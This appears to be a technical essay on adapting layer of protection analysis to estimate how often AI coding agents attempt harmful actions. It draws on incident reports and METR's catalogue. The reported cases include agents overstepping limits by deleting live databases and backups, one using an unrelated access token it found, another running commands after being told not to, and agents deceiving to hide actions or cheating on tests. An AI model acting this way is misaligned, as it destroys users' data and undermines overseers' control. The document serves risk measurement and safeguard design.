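# Estimating how often AI agents attempt harmful actions

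## What an initiating event is, and how the method uses it

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and change database records. People give agents whole tasks and often don't supervise them. Sometimes an agent takes a step that would destroy something its user wanted to keep, spend money nobody had approved, or make an irreversible change. Anyone choosing safeguards for an agent needs to know roughly how often this happens, because a safeguard that fails one time in a hundred is good enough for an event that happens once in ten years but not for one that happens every day.

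The chemical industry has long had the same problem with pumps, valves and control loops, and one tool it uses is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), the part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers that publishes the method, describes it as a simplified quantitative tool that relies on conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. The analysis starts from an initiating event, which CCPS defines as the smallest combination of failures or errors that can start an incident sequence. The initiating event frequency is the expected number of such events per year, before the analyst accounts for any safeguards.

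### One cause, one consequence

A LOPA usually follows a broader review in which a team lists the ways a plant could go wrong. As AIChE's *LOPA — A Valuable Risk-Reduction Tool* explains, the analyst then takes cause-consequence pairs one at a time. A tank that can overflow because a level controller fails, or because an operator opens the wrong valve, gives two scenarios and two calculations. Each has the same form:

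harm frequency = initiating event frequency × probability of the enabling conditions × failure probabilities of the protection layers × conditional modifiers

An enabling condition is a circumstance that must be present for the initiating event to lead to harm but does not itself cause the event. AIChE stresses in its summary of the guidelines on the subject that an enabling condition is neither a failure nor a safeguard. A protection layer is a device, system or human action that can stop the scenario independently of its cause and of the other layers. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when needed. Conditional modifiers are probabilities that apply after dangerous material has been released, such as the chance that a vapour cloud ignites or that someone is standing in it.

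Only the first term, the frequency of the initiating event, has a unit, because the other terms are probabilities. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes a common mistake in which the analyst enters a second frequency where a probability belongs and gets an answer in events per year squared. In its example of the correct form, the heating on a water pipe in Houston loses power once a year and freezing weather covers about one week in 52, so the pipe freezes about 0.02 times a year. This assumes that the cold did not cause the power loss.

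A fuller example has all four kinds of term. Suppose a reactor's control loop fails 0.1 times a year, and the failure is dangerous only in one operating mode, which holds half the time. An automatic shutdown system fails 1 time in 100, letting vapour escape, and the vapour ignites 1 time in 10. The loop then fails in the dangerous mode 0.05 times a year, vapour escapes 0.0005 times a year, and a fire starts 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years.

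The analyst compares that figure with the frequency the company has decided to tolerate. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes this step in setting the reliability of shutdown systems. The scenario passes if the limit is one fire in 10,000 years, but if the limit is one in 100,000 years, the plant needs another layer of protection or a better one. When the factors are rounded to powers of ten, the analyst only has to add exponents, and Bridges and colleagues point out that sums like 1+1+2=4 don't require software.

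*Cyber LOPA* (2020), which extends the method to attacks on a plant's computers, writes the calculation more generally as the rate of the initiating event times the probability that all the layers fail together. Multiplying the layers' separate failure probabilities gives that joint probability only if the layers fail independently. If one broken sensor both upsets the control loop and keeps the shutdown system from detecting the problem, the shutdown system's 1 in 100 chance of failing rises to nearly 1, and the fire happens about once in 200 years.

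### The same terms for a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a test system. It concludes that the database is corrupt and issues a command to delete it, but the command contains the address of the live database. Each term of the chemical example has a counterpart here.

| Term | Chemical plant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | The control loop fails | The agent issues an unauthorised command to delete the database |
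| Enabling condition | The reactor is in its hazardous mode | Credentials for the live database are within the agent's reach |
| Protection layer | Automatic shutdown system | A check that holds destructive commands for human approval |
| Conditional modifier | The vapour ignites | No usable backup exists |
| Harm | Fire | Permanent loss of the data |

Some of these placements are debatable. An analyst could count a backup as a protection layer, because it prevents permanent loss, or as a modifier, because it matters only after the deletion has run. Either choice works as long as the analyst counts the backup only once.

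The larger difference is in the first row. A control loop is equipment with a maintenance history, and engineers have failure records for thousands like it. The agent's rate depends on the model, the work it gets and how many copies are running, any of which can change within a month.

### Why the event is the attempt

The initiating event here is an attempt, which is an action the agent issues that would do unauthorised damage if conditions allowed and nothing stopped it. The action counts whether or not it runs, so a delete command that fails because the agent's credentials are read-only is still an attempt. A plan to delete the database that the agent writes out and then abandons is not an attempt, because the agent issued no action. A deletion that the user clearly ordered is not an attempt either, even if the order was unwise. The agent's motive doesn't matter, so an agent that issues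 a command to delete the live database because it mistook it for a test copy has still made an attempt.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, similarly classifies any action aimed at a resource the operator has not sanctioned as an out-of-scope attempt, regardless of intent. This category is wider in one respect, because it includes reading a forbidden file, which would not start a data-loss scenario. Counts made under the two definitions are therefore not interchangeable.

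The initiating event frequency should count attempts, even though damage is easier to see, because the number of losses already reflects the effect of the safeguards. Suppose agents at a company make 200 attempts a year to delete live data, and an approval check stops 99 in every 100, so the company loses two databases a year. If an analyst enters those two losses as the initiating event frequency and then multiplies by 0.01 for the approval check, the result is 0.02 losses a year, which is too low by a factor of 100 because it counts the check twice.

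Damage counts also become unreliable when an agent's surroundings change. Bouke writes the chance that an agent's action takes effect outside its scope at a given step as *e = a × b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt and *b* is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. A value of 1 in 1,000 for *e* could come from an agent that tries at one step in ten against a boundary that blocks 99 attempts in 100, or from an agent that tries at one step in a thousand with no boundary at all. The two would have similar damage counts, but if the boundary were removed, the first agent's actions would take effect outside its scope at one step in ten, 100 times as often as before.

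A blocked attempt therefore has to count as an initiating event. Bridges and colleagues report that staff at chemical plants underestimate failure rates partly because they leave out failures that someone found and fixed before they caused harm. They think a healthy plant should record 20 to 100 near misses for each loss, and they put the actual ratio in the industry at about 2. The public record on AI agents probably also leaves out many blocked attempts. In 20 of the 22 incident reports that Bouke audited, from January 2025 to September 2026, the environment had let the out-of-scope action take effect. People seldom publish a report when a permission check blocks a command, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often boundaries fail.

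Attempts are harder to count for agents than for valves, because a blocked agent can keep trying. If it tries the deletion again through a script and then through an administrator's console, the log will show three refused commands. Analysts can count these as one attempt or three, but Bouke is right to insist that they choose the unit beforehand and apply it the same way everywhere. The choice also changes what the approval check's failure probability means. If each command counts as an attempt, it is the chance that the check misses a single command, but if all three count as one attempt, it is the higher chance that the check misses at least one of them.

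Bouke adds that the split between *a* and *b* does not cleanly separate the agent from its environment, because how likely the agent is to try depends on what the environment offers and on earlier refusals. In LOPA terms, the layer and the initiating event are therefore not quite independent. A new permission check could lead to more attempts even though fewer succeed.

Counting blocked attempts can also produce frequencies far above those that LOPA usually handles, and at high frequencies, simply multiplying the frequency by the layer's failure probability can give misleading results. Bridges and colleagues describe a layer that engineers test once a year, with a failure probability of 0.01 and ten demands a year. Multiplying gives 0.1 harmful events a year. Their corrected figure is 0.02, the rate at which the layer itself breaks down, because this kind of equipment works until it breaks,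 and the next demand then causes harm.

Whether the correction applies to agents depends on how the safeguard fails. A permission check that someone disabled and forgot is like the broken equipment, so the correction applies. If a classifier misjudges one destructive command in a hundred, and each command has a separate chance of being misjudged, multiplying the attempt rate by the failure probability works however frequent the attempts are.

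### Attempts per what

The formula uses the number of attempts per year, which logs and tests rarely give directly. They usually give attempts per tool call (a single action by the agent), per session (one run from instruction to end), or per hour of agent running time. The number of calls, sessions or hours is the exposure, and multiplying the rate by a year's exposure gives the yearly frequency. For example, a hypothetical company runs 20,000 sessions a year, each with 100 calls and lasting half an hour, and its agents make one attempt per 100,000 calls. Its yearly exposure is 2 million calls, 20,000 sessions or 10,000 hours, and its yearly frequency is 20 attempts.

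| Unit | Rate | Exposure in a year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 0.00001 | 2,000,000 calls | 20 |
| Session | 0.001 | 20,000 sessions | 20 |
| Agent-hour | 0.002 | 10,000 hours | 20 |
| Year | 20 | 1 year | 20 |

All four rows describe the same agents, but a change in how the agents work can change one rate and not another. If sessions grow to 200 calls each and the risk per call stays constant, the rate per session doubles. If a faster model makes the same calls in half the time, the rate per hour doubles, although the agent behaves no worse. If a model finishes the same jobs in half as many calls but makes as many attempts as before, the rate per call doubles. The yearly figure doubles to 40 with the longer sessions and stays at 20 in the other two cases. A company needs the yearly figure to estimate its own risk, but that figure also depends on how many sessions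 the company runs, so it is a poor measure of any particular model.

The best unit for applying a rate to a new setting depends on what causes attempts. If each command carries its own small chance of error, a rate per call is sensible. But some attempts seem to arise from the task. Bouke calculates from developers' published figures that agents engaged in out-of-scope coordination about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they did solve. This ratio covers one kind of misbehaviour and may not hold for deletions. If a similar ratio does hold, the risk is mostly in tasks the agent cannot finish, but an average per call spreads it evenly over all the work. A rate per session for each kind of task would then be better.

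"Per session" can mean either the average number of attempts in a session or the share of sessions with at least one attempt. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) has formulas of both broad types. Its policy violation rate averages over runs, while its intervention rate divides all human interventions by all steps. Converting a figure of one type into the other requires knowing how many steps the runs had.

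Even the step count may not be enough. Bouke considers a case with a limit of ten steps, in which an agent is equally likely at each step to finish the job properly or to break out of its scope. If each chance is 1 in 100, about 9% of runs end in a breakout. If each is 1 in 10, about 45% do. The risk per run is only about five times higher in the second case, even though the risk per step is ten times higher, because most runs end before the tenth step. A rate measured under one step limit therefore cannot be used as a rate per step, or as the rate under another limit.

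High exposure also makes very small rates matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if more than a billion people run agents continuously in the future, a failure probability of one in a billion could still mean many failures.

### Where the method came from, and who has brought it to AI

LOPA grew out of arguments about how many safeguards were enough. According to CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the book that set out the method, companies had sometimes settled these arguments by emotional appeal or by deferring to whoever was loudest. In the late 1980s, an American trade association for chemical manufacturers called for "sufficient layers of protection" but gave no way to determine what was sufficient. CCPS outlined a method in its 1993 guidelines on automation, and several companies developed it on their own. After they compared notes at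 a 1997 conference in Atlanta, CCPS formed a team to write the book.

Two companion volumes followed, one in 2014 on enabling conditions and conditional modifiers and one in 2015 on initiating events and protection layers. Bridges and Dowell, who were among the principal authors in 2001, now think that industry overuses the method. They had expected engineers to apply it to a few per cent of scenarios, but some companies apply it to all of them. They also advise against using enabling conditions and modifiers in most cases, a dispute that matters when the method is applied to agents.

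LOPA has reached AI indirectly. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) applied the LOPA product to human-AI collaboration in process plants, which is still chemical engineering. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from other industries for companies trying to build human-level AI, and listed LOPA in an appendix of methods they had not selected. They described it as a simplified event tree with a single cause-consequence pair, and thought such tools might be too simple for catastrophic risks, in which technical, economic and political events interact.

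Leveson (2026) makes a related objection in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, arguing that older safety tools in general, including fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment, rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that no longer hold for systems full of software.

Both objections apply here, but less strongly than they do to the harm Koessler and Schuett considered, which was on the scale of millions of deaths. An agent deleting a database is a bounded event with a recognisable start, which makes it much more like a failed control loop. Koessler and Schuett excluded hardware-reliability methods, but they said companies should reconsider them in some circumstances, such as when one AI system is used to keep another in check. A setup in which a second model screens a coding agent's commands before they run comes close to this.

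Later proposals have mostly adopted LOPA's structure without using its name. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates yearly risk from a fixed number of attempts per year, but these are attempts by people to misuse an assistant. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt fault trees and event trees to advanced AI and call for scenarios that run from initiating event to harm. They object that most published estimates cover only a model's capabilities, which are an input to a risk model and not a substitute for its result.

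The most similar method is the formula in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026). It multiplies the frequency of a threat by its reachability, exploitability, severity and potential to spread, then divides by the effectiveness of the controls. To avoid double counting, factors that make an attack more likely or worse go only in the numerator, and factors that make it harder or speed recovery go only in the denominator. The scores are useful only for comparison, as Karim and colleagues say. LOPA instead gives a result in events per year, which a company can compare with a limit, but only if the number it starts from is a real frequency.

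### What an error in the first number does

If the initiating event is ten times as frequent as estimated, the harm is ten times as frequent as calculated, whatever protective layers lie between them. For example, if the control loop in the chemical example fails once a year rather than once in ten years, the frequency of fire rises from 0.00005 to 0.0005 a year. A scenario that met a limit of 0.0001 then exceeds it fivefold.

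An error in a layer's failure probability affects the result in the same way. The initiating event's frequency is harder to handle because it has no upper limit. An analyst who knows nothing about a company's backups can enter 1 for the probability that none is usable and be certain of not understating the risk, but no frequency is safe in this way. The same frequency is also usually used in several scenarios. A delete command may cause a permanent loss, an outage or a breach of contract, so an error in its frequency shifts all of those results in the same direction.

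Bridges and colleagues estimate that any factor in a LOPA is typically uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and that the result is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain factor. They do not expect the errors to cancel, because the same management runs the equipment and the safeguards. They cite nuclear power as a warning. Licensing studies put the chance of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year, but the five publicly known meltdowns in some 9,000 reactor-years make the observed rate about 600 times higher. They consider any calculated risk below 0.0001 a year unsupportable, which would rule out the 0.00005 in the example above, and they trust comparisons between alternatives more than the figures themselves.

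The initiating event frequency matters less when comparing safeguards. If two approval checks guard against the same delete command, the frequency cancels out, and the better check is better however often the agent attempts the command. But the frequency is needed to judge whether either check is good enough. For agents, little of the data needed for that judgment is public. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examined a coding agent working inside a leading AI laboratory and did not attempt a definitive risk assessment because the necessary operational data are not publicly available.

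## Incident reports: which harmful actions occur, and how to classify them

Companies publish little about how their agents behave day to day, so most public knowledge of harmful actions comes from people who lost something and wrote about it. Their accounts show which actions occur and what led to them, but can't be used to estimate how often they occur. An analyst needs to know the actions and their causes before counting anything, because each pair of cause and consequence is a separate scenario in LOPA.

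### Five deletions and a false attribution

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of losing the platform behind his DataTalks.Club courses. On 26 February he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another, smaller website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases and keeps a "state file" listing what it has created. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put the smaller site in the same Terraform setup as the live course platform, against Claude's advice.

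The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the platform and began building everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then wrote that removing the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner, and ran `terraform destroy`. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of student work, along with the surrounding servers and network and every snapshot Grigorev could see. Amazon's support staff found one more snapshot on their side and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion.

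*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026) describes a deletion that the user had not asked for. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the request. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, and Crane did not know that it also permitted deletions.

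The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so a single request deleted both in nine seconds. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. The Verge reported in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* that the company eventually recovered the data, but Halamish and Tokarev (2026) wrote in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a month after the event, that some of it was permanently lost.

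When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge advises caution with details that come from the chatbot. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not describe what produced the command.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post. In July 2026, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, the Prisma tool empties and then uses a disposable "shadow" database. The agent gave it the address of the live database as the shadow. Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated description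 that lacked two of them. Within minutes, the agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Part of the data was recovered from backups and other sources.

The evidence for a loss in September is weaker because it comes from one Reddit post that is no longer online. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026), a developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy, and that a Windows directory junction misled it. A junction is a folder that redirects to another folder, so files that appear to be inside a copy can be the originals.

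Cross also describes a case from 4 November in which William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages and lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) quotes a reply in which Claude blamed its own carelessness, but that explanation doesn't identify the error it made.

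The most widely reported case of the autumn was probably not an agent incident. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, where it deleted the whole edited season of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported the same day that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew of no AI involvement. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) described the AI claim as disputed within hours. The next day, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) still attributed the deletion to an agent, although its subheading gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup.

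*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on 19 October that TV4 had since investigated and found that a person had deleted the series, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again and the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 has a stake in the finding, but only anonymous sources contradict it. The case therefore doesn't belong in a count of agents' attempts, and anyone who added it to a database on the first day should have removed it five days later.

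### What two collections hold

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has catalogued 44 incidents so far in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). It chose 18 of them from more than 100 cheating solutions it had found in its own capability tests, keeping those that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR searched with the help of an AI agent, and it believes that most of these happened in real use. Companies taking part in a METR assessment supplied the last two anonymously. The catalogue excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

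METR grades each incident on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They range from agents that stayed within the bounds of the task to agents that resisted an active human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks incidents within each tier. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

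No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs in any of the 44 incidents, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an incident in which an agent did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR does acknowledge that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

The catalogue also covers different events from the attempts counted in LOPA. METR includes only actions that the agent took deliberately and that were clearly against the user's intention, and many of its entries are cases of cheating on a test, which destroys nothing. In LOPA, an action can count as an attempt whatever the agent's motive. Grigorev's agent appears to have been trying to do as he asked, so the incident would not qualify for METR's list, but the agent's command starts a data-loss scenario.

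Halamish and Tokarev, of the security vendor Cyera, compiled a collection that comes closer to what LOPA needs. They gathered 7,246 public records dated from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of system failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an autonomous system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

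| Category in Cyera's collection | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weak access control, bypassed guardrails, escalated privileges | 59 |
| Exposure of data and secrets | 22 |
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 |
| Disruption of a service or physical system | 30 |
| Silent corruption of data or results | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

The categories add up to 218, 30 more than the 188 cases. Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference, but some cases may appear twice, or some of the 218 may involve attackers. Deletions are the largest group, at 35% if the total is 188 or 30% if it is 218, and coding agents account for most of them.

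Several of the other cases are not attempts by an agent. In one data exposure case, records from an AI customer-service platform at Sears sat in a publicly accessible database, a storage error that could do harm without any agent acting. The service disruption group includes robotaxis that froze in the street. Cyera is also a vendor that gains from a large total. Its list is useful as evidence that a kind of event occurs, but an analyst should read the individual cases before using any of its numbers.

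### Sorting by cause

Cyera's categories mostly describe consequences. To estimate a frequency, an analyst also has to separate causes, because two deletions with the same result can depend on different circumstances. Many cases can be sorted by asking whether the user would have accepted the action if everything the agent believed had been true. Grigorev wanted the duplicates gone, so he would have accepted a command that destroyed only duplicates. Crane had not asked for any deletion, so deleting the volume would have been unauthorised even if it had held only test data.

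Five causes cover most of the documented cases. The last column is an inference about what would make each of them more common.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Example | What probably drives its frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The user wanted this kind of action, but the command pointed to the wrong object | DataTalks.Club | Number of destructive commands |
| False belief about the environment | The command pointed to the object the agent meant, but the agent was wrong about what it was or what the command would do to it | The July database; the 48,218 files | How unusual the setup is |
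| Misread instruction | The agent acted on a reading that the user's words do not support | Running commands after an order to run nothing | Number and clarity of instructions |
| Overeager step | The agent understood the task and took a further step that nobody had authorised | PocketOS | How often the agent meets an obstacle |
| Hostile instructions | An outsider planted a request for the action in material the agent read | None of the five deletions | How much outside text the agent reads, and how many people attack it |

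The distinction between a wrong target and a false belief is small but workable. Grigorev's agent had the wrong target because it meant to destroy one set of resources but used a list of another. In the July case, the agent may have mistaken the live database for a disposable one, or it may not have known that Prisma empties the shadow database. The public account doesn't show which, but the case counts as a false belief about the environment either way. A false belief also played a part in 2026 when Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

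The example of a misread instruction comes from Crane's list of earlier complaints about Cursor. In December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the mode that should have restricted the agent. The bug explains why the commands weren't blocked, but the agent still issued them, so the event counts as an attempt and the bug as the failure of a protection layer.

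Nobody has published enough about Baude's files to tell whether the agent misread the request or mixed up its targets. Such cases need a separate "undetermined" category, so that guesses don't inflate the others. Runaway spending is also hard to classify. Halamish and Tokarev describe three agents that each ran up a bill of $47,000 in an endless loop, one of them by making 2.3 million calls to an outside service over a weekend. Each call may have been acceptable, and only the total was unauthorised. It makes sense to count each loop as one event and to classify loops separately from deletions, because a check on single commands would probably miss them.

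Published taxonomies serve purposes other than counting incidents. Microsoft's list of failure modes in agentic systems includes misalignment, misuse of tools and planning errors. The PocketOS deletion could go under any of these. Such overlap is fine in a checklist for designers but prevents a count in which each event appears once. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that all seven failure modes Microsoft added in 2026 assume an attacker. The 2026 top ten for agents from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has an entry called "Rogue Agents" that covers harmful behaviour without an attacker in control, but according to Cyera such events remain edge cases in a framework built around adversaries.

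Cyera sells protection against the failures it finds missing from those lists, but its description still matters for counting. An analyst using the OWASP list would probably put four of the five causes in the table under one heading, or spread them over headings meant for attacks. Overeager steps and wrong targets need separate counts because a company could reduce overeager steps by giving agents tasks they can finish, and wrong targets by keeping live and test resources apart.

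The choice of source can also change the recorded cause. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor with text labeled "AI generated", attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". An analyst working from that sentence would record a misread instruction, while Crane's own account points to an overeager step. The entry also lists a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. Anyone classifying incidents should go back to the first-hand account wherever one exists.

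### Rules for counting

The analyst should assign each event exactly one cause. Otherwise the same event could enter two scenarios and be counted twice when their frequencies are added. Where several errors combine, the cause should be the earliest one that took the agent outside what the user had authorised. At PocketOS, the decision to delete a volume came before the mistake about which data the volume held, so the cause is an overeager step.

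Repeated tries at the same goal within one session count as one event. The 48,218 deleted files are one event, and so are three refused commands aimed at one database. If the agent deletes a database and later in the same session makes an unrelated payment, the analyst should record two events. Because one event can include several tries, a safeguard's failure probability has to cover all of them.

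Incident records should list severity separately from cause, and give both the actual loss and the loss that would have occurred without any recovery. Baude lost little because of Dropbox, but the action could have destroyed a year's notes. Excluding the incident as harmless would risk counting the backup's effect twice. METR's axes measure how much oversight it would have taken to stop an agent, not how severe the harm was, and an agent can destroy a database without deceiving anyone.

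The last rule is that the count should depend on whether the agent issued the command, regardless of who was at fault for allowing it. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites a Financial Times report that an outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 followed changes that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make. Amazon called it a user error, while Halamish and Tokarev list it among the damage that agents caused. Both descriptions can be true, because an engineer can give an agent too much access and the agent can then issue the destructive command.

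Grigorev's case shows how the rules work together.

| Question | Entry for DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|
| Was it an attempt? | Yes. Grigorev had asked the agent to delete only the duplicates |
| How many events? | One. The same command removed the database and the snapshots |
| Cause | Wrong target |
| Preconditions | Live platform and new site in one Terraform setup; old state file within the agent's reach; commands ran without a manual review |
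| Loss without recovery | Two and a half years of course data |
| Actual loss | About 24 hours offline and a 10% higher cloud bill |
| Evidence | First-hand timeline; Amazon's support staff confirmed the deletion request |

The first answer is open to challenge, because Grigorev read the agent's announcement that it would run `terraform destroy` and let it go ahead, and he describes the incident as his own fault. But he believed the command would remove only the duplicates, so he did not authorise the agent to destroy the platform. The duplicate resources the agent created earlier do not count as a second event, because creating them destroyed nothing and Grigorev had allowed the agent to run that command.

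### What case reports can supply, and why they give no rate

A good case report can describe a complete scenario, including steps that would be hard to invent. The command that emptied the July database is meant for comparing two database structures, so few people would think to include it in a list of dangerous commands. A search of the agent's logs only for words such as "delete" and "drop" would miss it.

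The reports also show which circumstances occur together. In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups the owner was relying on. In such a setup, an analyst can't treat losing the data and losing the backups as independent events.

A rate is a different matter. The number of public reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = sessions × attempts per session × share of attempts that do damage × share of damaging attempts that someone reports

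Only the number of reports is known. If agents ran 100 million sessions in the period covered by Cyera's 65 reported deletions, and people reported 1 deletion in 100, then there were 6,500 deletions, or one in about 15,000 sessions. If agents instead ran 10 billion sessions and people reported half of the deletions, then there were 130, or one in about 77 million sessions. These rates differ by a factor of 5,000, and the 65 reports fit both equally well. Both rates count only deletions that happened, so the rate of attempts would be higher by an unknown amount.

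The missing denominator also makes incident counts unreliable for comparing periods, models or companies. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, but the number rose sharply from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents in companies, so the rate per session could have stayed level or even fallen. All five deletions described above involved Claude models, which could reflect a fault in the models or how many people use them for this kind of work. Of the 24 public incidents in METR's catalogue, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models, so a company that discloses more will look worse.

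People probably report a larger share of some kinds of incidents than of others. A founder whose customers cannot find their bookings has reason to complain publicly, and a deletion that takes nine seconds is likely to attract press coverage. Companies have reasons not to disclose other incidents. Halamish and Tokarev believe that exposed secrets and bypassed access controls are especially underreported, because organisations can fix them quietly or never notice them. According to a CNBC report that Nolan cites, an internal Amazon document initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting for which the document was prepared.

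Private accounts also suggest that public collections miss many incidents. The programmer Herb Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from people in different companies and industries about agents that deleted production data or acted after being explicitly told not to. Mascellino (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA in which 65% of enterprises said they had seen AI agents act out of scope. If that share held for just 1,000 companies, 650 would have seen this, more than three times the number of attacker-free cases in Cyera's collection.

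The survey does not supply the missing rate either. The 65% is a share of companies and is not based on a count of sessions. A company whose agent once opened the wrong file and a company that loses a database every month would both answer yes. The figure does make it hard to treat the public cases as a nearly full count.

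## The statistics of turning counts into a yearly frequency

A company that keeps logs of its own agents has the number that public incident reports lack, which is how many sessions lie behind each count. It can then build up the initiating event frequency one kind of work at a time:

yearly frequency = sum over task types of (sessions per year × probability of an attempt per session)

Here the probability is the share of sessions with at least one attempt. When attempts are rare, this is almost the same as the average number of attempts per session.

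### Weighting by task mix

Suppose a company runs 200,000 agent sessions a year, divided among three kinds of work.

| Task type | Sessions per year | Probability of an attempt | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code in an isolated copy | 150,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 |
| Answering questions from a database | 40,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 |
| Moving data between live systems | 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
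| All work | 200,000 | | 23.5 |

Data moves make up 5% of the sessions and cause 85% of the attempts. If the company doubled its data moves and cut code edits by the same number of sessions, the number of attempts would rise to about 43 a year with no change in the agent. A test suite that gave each task type a third of its runs would find attempts in about 1 run in 1,450. Multiplying that rate by 200,000 sessions gives 137 attempts a year, nearly six times too many.

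Weighting by use comes from software reliability engineering. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes an operational profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system, and proposes that developers divide their effort accordingly. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines the profile as a complete set of operations with their probabilities, where an operation is a major task that returns control to the system when it ends. In Musa's (1999) example of a telephone product, 18% of operations were voice calls answered without a pager and 15% were faxes. An agent's task mix can be listed in the same way, with the share of sessions that each type of task makes up.

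A failure rate therefore describes a program in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that one operating system's reliability differed greatly from site to site, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. The task-mix formula handles part of this problem by reweighting task types that the analyst has measured, but it can't supply a rate for a task type that nobody has tried.

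Evidence from OpenAI suggests that using a realistic mix of prompts is worth the effort. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. They then compared those rates with the rates after release. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. For the same categories, tests using prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had previously caused problems predicted the direction 54% of the time.

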